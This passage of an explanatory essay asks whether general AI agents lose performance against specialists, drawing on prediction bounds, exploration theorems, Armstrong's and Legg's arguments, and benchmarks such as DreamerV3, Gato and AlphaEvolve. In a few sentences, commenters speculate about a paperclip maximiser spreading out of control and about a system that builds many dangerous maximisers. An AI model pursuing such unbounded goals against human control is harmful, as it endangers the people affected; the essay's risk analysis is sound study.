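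In a blog post about the paper, Natnael Getahun (2026) argues that the comparison with animals and companies is misleading, because an animal can't easily change its environment, but engineers can change an AI's design and its supply of computing power. He wants researchers to reduce negative transfer rather than give up on general systems, and asks of an AI that folds both proteins and laundry, "If it's cheap and really good at both tasks, why not?" More computing power doesn't answer the argument from scarcity, since a specialist could use it too. But his question is the right one, because a small enough loss on each task would be worth accepting to avoid building thousands of separate systems.

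Goldfeder and colleagues are less opposed to generality than their slogan suggests. They propose that the field aim for an AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would learn each skill when it needed it, which is one way to serve many goals with limited resources.

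### Costs that grow slowly and costs that grow fast

In some settings, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much performance is lost by being general. The loss is smallest in prediction. Suppose a cook knows that each guest belongs to one of 1,000 types, and has a model of each type that gives probabilities for the guest's marks, but doesn't know which type tonight's guest is. The cook can average the 1,000 models, starting with a weight of 1/1,000 on each and shifting weight towards the models that predict well.

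The earlier comparison of coin-flip predictors scored them in bits. In nats, the usual mathematical unit, a predictor's cost is −ln p whenever something happens to which it gave probability p, so a fair coin flip costs about 0.69 nats instead of one bit. Let P_i(x) be the probability that model i gives to the whole sequence of marks x. With N models, the mixture gives x the probability

M(x) = (1/N) × (P_1(x) + P_2(x) + … + P_N(x))

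This sum contains P_i(x) for every i, so M(x) is at least P_i(x)/N. Taking logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P_i(x) + ln N

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of its best model by at most ln N nats. For 1,000 models, this is 6.9 nats, about the loss from guessing ten coin flips. Over a year of nightly dinners, it averages less than 0.02 nats per dinner. The bound holds whatever the guest does. It is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it compares the mixture only with its own models, which also predict poorly on patternless sequences.

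Searching can take far more computation. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 programs and knows that one of them will solve the problem, but not which one. The engineer can run them in turn, one step each, until one succeeds. If the right program needs T steps, this takes at most 1,000 × T steps, so a one-minute job could take nearly 17 hours. With N programs, the limit is N × T steps.

No better schedule avoids this in general. If each of the 1,000 programs tries a different key in a lock and only one key fits, the engineer faces a needle objective and needs 500.5 tries on average. The cook gets much better information because each mark from the guest tests all 1,000 models at once.

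The factor of N disappears if somebody tells the engineer which program to use. Picking one of 1,000 programs takes a ten-bit message. An agent that knows its goal often already has this information, since "make paperclips" also indicates which skills to use. But the agent still has to store all the skills, and the cook still has to run 1,000 models to average them.

Learning to act falls between these cases. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that explores a small environment without any reward. Afterwards, for each of N tasks, it receives samples of the reward for the steps it recorded, and has to produce a good plan for every task. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to

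(ln N + ι) × H^5 × S × A / ε²

As before, S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, and ε is the allowed shortfall. ι is a logarithm that appears even for a single task.

As in the work of Jin and colleagues, one set of records serves every task. Extra tasks matter only because the reward samples are noisy, and the more tasks there are, the more likely it is that noise will mislead the agent about at least one. A modest amount of extra data sharply reduces that chance. With ten states, four actions, five steps, ten million episodes and a 1% chance of failure, ι is about 26. Going from one task to 1,000 adds 6.9 to ι, so the bound rises by about a quarter.

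Zhang and colleagues also prove that some growth with ln N is unavoidable in their setting, so an agent that has to estimate rewards from samples can never be ready for an unlimited number of tasks. Jin and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the agent is given each reward function exactly.

For a fixed list of goals of moderate length, the proven bound on the data needed is close to the bound for a single goal only when the plan has to be very accurate. Ridel and Cohen's formula has a second term, and with 100 states and 20 steps, that term is the larger one unless ε, the allowed error, is below 1/2,000 of a point on a scale where a plan can earn up to 20 points. With four actions, an earlier algorithm by Li and colleagues needed ε to be below about two trillionths of a point. These are limits on what people have proved, and less data may be enough at ordinary accuracy.

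| Situation | Extra cost of covering N goals or models | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging N predictive models | at most ln N nats of accuracy, plus running all N models | 6.9 nats |
| Exploring once for N tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | ln N added to a logarithmic factor | about a quarter more episodes in the small example |
| Choosing among N stored programs when told which to use | log₂ N bits, plus storing all N programs | 10 bits |
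| Running N programs in turn without knowing which works | up to N times as long | up to 1,000 times |

All four situations are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, so the theorem can't be what determines the price.

### Could a stronger theorem hold?

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who also defended the orthogonality thesis, asked whether some theorem more restrictive than no-free-lunch might be true. He wondered whether any generalist would be pitifully weak compared with a specialist, and whether every computable version of AIXI would perform badly.

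Armstrong illustrated this with a toy model. An agent has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale up to 100, and its power is the product of the three. He supposed that three designs take equal effort to build. The balanced design (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, the design (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and the lopsided design (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. The lopsided design is the most powerful even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. He also supposed that specialists don't combine well, so that joining a social genius to a spatial genius gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205.

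The model shows that his worry is coherent, but its numbers are assumed. If the same effort could also build (15, 15, 15), the balanced agent would have a power of 3,375 and win.

Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence is possible, and listed reasons why his conjecture might fail. One could connect specialists in a network, or build a program that is good at writing specialised programs. He worried that both answers assume the hard part is solved, since people already find it difficult to work with computers, and general programming skill may itself require general intelligence. When a commenter pointed out that we already know an optimal way to combine expert predictions, he answered that the difficulty lies in combining experts on different subjects. One example from the discussion was an expedition like Columbus's, where averaging predictions doesn't settle how the planner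 should divide time between charming royalty and inspecting ships.

The best evidence against the conjecture in that discussion came from evolution. The commenter Wei Dai asked why, if specialists are so much better, evolution hadn't filled every niche with specialised minds before humans moved into them. Humans learned chemical engineering and programming, which no species evolved to do. Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning may go a long way, so human success may be weak evidence of how hard it is to become more general. Wei Dai thought it would be surprising if returns to general ability began to diminish just above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann.

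Theorems of the kind Armstrong had in mind exist for prediction. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers binary sequences that some program can generate. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Simple predictors can learn some very complicated sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. Legg asked whether a simple predictor could learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

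A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of fewer than n bits must itself be nearly n bits long. To see why, take any predictor and build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of its next guess. The predictor is wrong every time, but a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this sequence would be one of those it is supposed to learn. Legg's proof gives the predictor unlimited data and computing power. It also doesn't average over objectives, so the objection that real objectives aren't uniformly distributed doesn't affect it.

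However, Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all of those sequences. There may be nearly 2^n of them, so program length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sequences covered. A 1,000-bit predictor could cover more sequences than there are atoms in the universe. But Legg's construction runs all the short programs side by side, which no real computer could do for n = 1,000. A theorem that confirmed Armstrong's fear would have to be about computing time, and about problems that people care about.

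An agent must also learn an accurate predictive model of its environment to be good at many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any agent that performs nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, by showing how to recover the model from the agent's behaviour under different goals. So an agent can't become general by learning a collection of habits without learning how its environment works, and nobody can build a general agent for an environment that can't be modelled well.

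The theorem supports Millidge's view that generality requires extra knowledge, but it also shows that this requirement is easier to meet. The agent needs one world model for all its goals, and a trained policy that handles enough goals already contains one. The theorem doesn't require the model to be a separate component, so the agent doesn't need the neat separation of parts that Millidge doubted.

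### An agent with one odd goal

Everything so far concerns the resources needed to serve many goals. An agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay doesn't need a replaceable goal or the skills that only other goals would use. By Millidge's argument, this agent seems to need fewer resources, since its engineers can train it for that goal from start to finish.

A capable sand-counter does need many skills. It might have to raise money, repair drones and keep tourists off the beach. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that people could corner a paperclip maximiser before it spread out of control if it was poor at mining, exploration and research. An ambitious agent therefore has to be good at many intermediate goals, and faces at least some of the drawbacks of generality whatever its final goal. But an agent with a respectable final goal would have these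 intermediate goals too. The difficulty of achieving them comes from the agent's ambition and has little to do with how odd its final goal is.

An unusual goal can be harder to pursue because nobody has prepared for it. Chess programs have opening tables because people have studied chess for centuries, but nobody has compiled similar tables for counting sand. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay made a related guess about foundation models, the large models that companies train on huge collections of text and then adapt to many uses. The guess was that these models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a person might have. If so, adapting one to a goal that nobody has ever had could take extra work.

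This doesn't contradict the strong form of the thesis, because a person paid by aliens to count sand would also have no opening tables at the start.

Somebody who wanted agents with many different odd goals could also avoid making each one general. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a system that specialises in creating other specialists and might be very good at building maximisers of many different things. Only the builder would have to handle a wide range of goals, so orthogonality would hold across the maximisers it could design, but not within each one at runtime. The commenter thought a horde of such maximisers could be more dangerous than a single general intelligence.

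### One method on many real objectives

No theorem gives the amount of performance a program loses by being good at many goals, but experiments can measure the loss on objectives that people bring to machines. The test closest to the no-free-lunch setting was a 2020 competition in black-box search at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson, McCourt and colleagues, 2021). The entrants' programs had to choose settings for machine-learning models, such as how fast a model learns, and saw only how well the model then performed. They ran without human help on objectives that the entrants hadn't seen, with 16 rounds of eight tries each.

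The organisers found that random search needed more than 100 times as many tries as the best entries to get equally good results. These entries used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values found so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. The method relies on similar settings giving similar results. The theorem guarantees that these programs do worse than random search on some objectives, but such objectives evidently aren't common in tuning machine-learning models. All the objectives came from that field, so the result doesn't show how the programs would do elsewhere.

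*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers a much wider range of tasks. The algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a world model from experience and then trains a policy on situations the model generates. Experts usually have to adjust a reinforcement-learning algorithm's settings for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 used one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, including video games, simulated robots and the block-building game Minecraft, and outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular kinds of task. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons.

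One DreamerV3 experiment is relevant to Millidge's claim that engineers save effort by ignoring information irrelevant to the reward. DreamerV3's world model learns partly by reconstructing what the agent observes and partly by predicting rewards. When the researchers removed each source of learning in turn, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which is unrelated to the goal. So knowledge that isn't tied to a goal can be worth learning even for an agent with one goal, at least while rewards are rare and observations are plentiful.

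DreamerV3 used the same learning method for 150 tasks, but the researchers trained a new network from scratch for each one, so each agent was a specialist. This is good evidence that engineers don't need to invent a new method for each goal, but it isn't evidence that one agent can switch between goals.

DeepMind's earlier system Gato did use a single network for everything. Reed, Żołna, Parisotto and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it to imitate experts at 604 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It scored more than half as well as the expert on about 450 of them. Its shortfall against the experts gives some idea of how much performance a network of that size loses by learning many tasks. But Gato was small, with 1.2 billion parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning many tasks from the effect of limited capacity.

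Another kind of test gives one system many written objectives. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than 50 open mathematics problems and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same system on 67 problems, where it again matched the best known results in most cases and beat several.

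AlphaEvolve's language models can use the problem description and a great deal of mathematics learned in training, so it isn't a black-box searcher. It works only on problems where somebody can write a program to score the answers, and most of what people want from each other can't be scored that way.

Direct comparisons between specialists and generalists have gone both ways. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared general models with o1-ioi, a system with hand-made strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under contest conditions, o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. A later general model, o3, reached gold-medal level without hand-made strategies. In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori and colleagues, 2023) reported that the general model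 GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, made 27% fewer errors on a set of medical examination questions than the best specialised model.

Neither comparison held resources equal. The general models were newer or larger, so a specialist built with the same resources might have done better, as the simple argument about specialists predicts. The comparisons do show that a year of general progress can help more than specialising. AlphaFold, by contrast, used a specialised design to solve a problem that general systems of the time could not.

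Current systems are still better at some tasks than others. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. NDTV reports no independent check of the proof. LeCun, one of the four who argued for specialisation, asked how there could be superintelligence when no car could yet drive itself everywhere, which he said most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. Others answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

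His comparison shows that ability doesn't spread evenly over the tasks people care about. It doesn't show a trade-off, which would mean that progress in mathematics came at the expense of driving. Different companies work on the two problems with different data.

People chose every objective in these experiments, usually ones on which they thought progress was possible. None of the researchers drew a goal at random from all the goals a machine could store, or rewarded an agent in Minecraft for something no player would want, such as keeping the number of visible blue blocks prime. Testing such rewards in the same game with the same algorithm would show how much of DreamerV3's success depends on the regularity of the game, and how much on the regularity of the goals people set in it.
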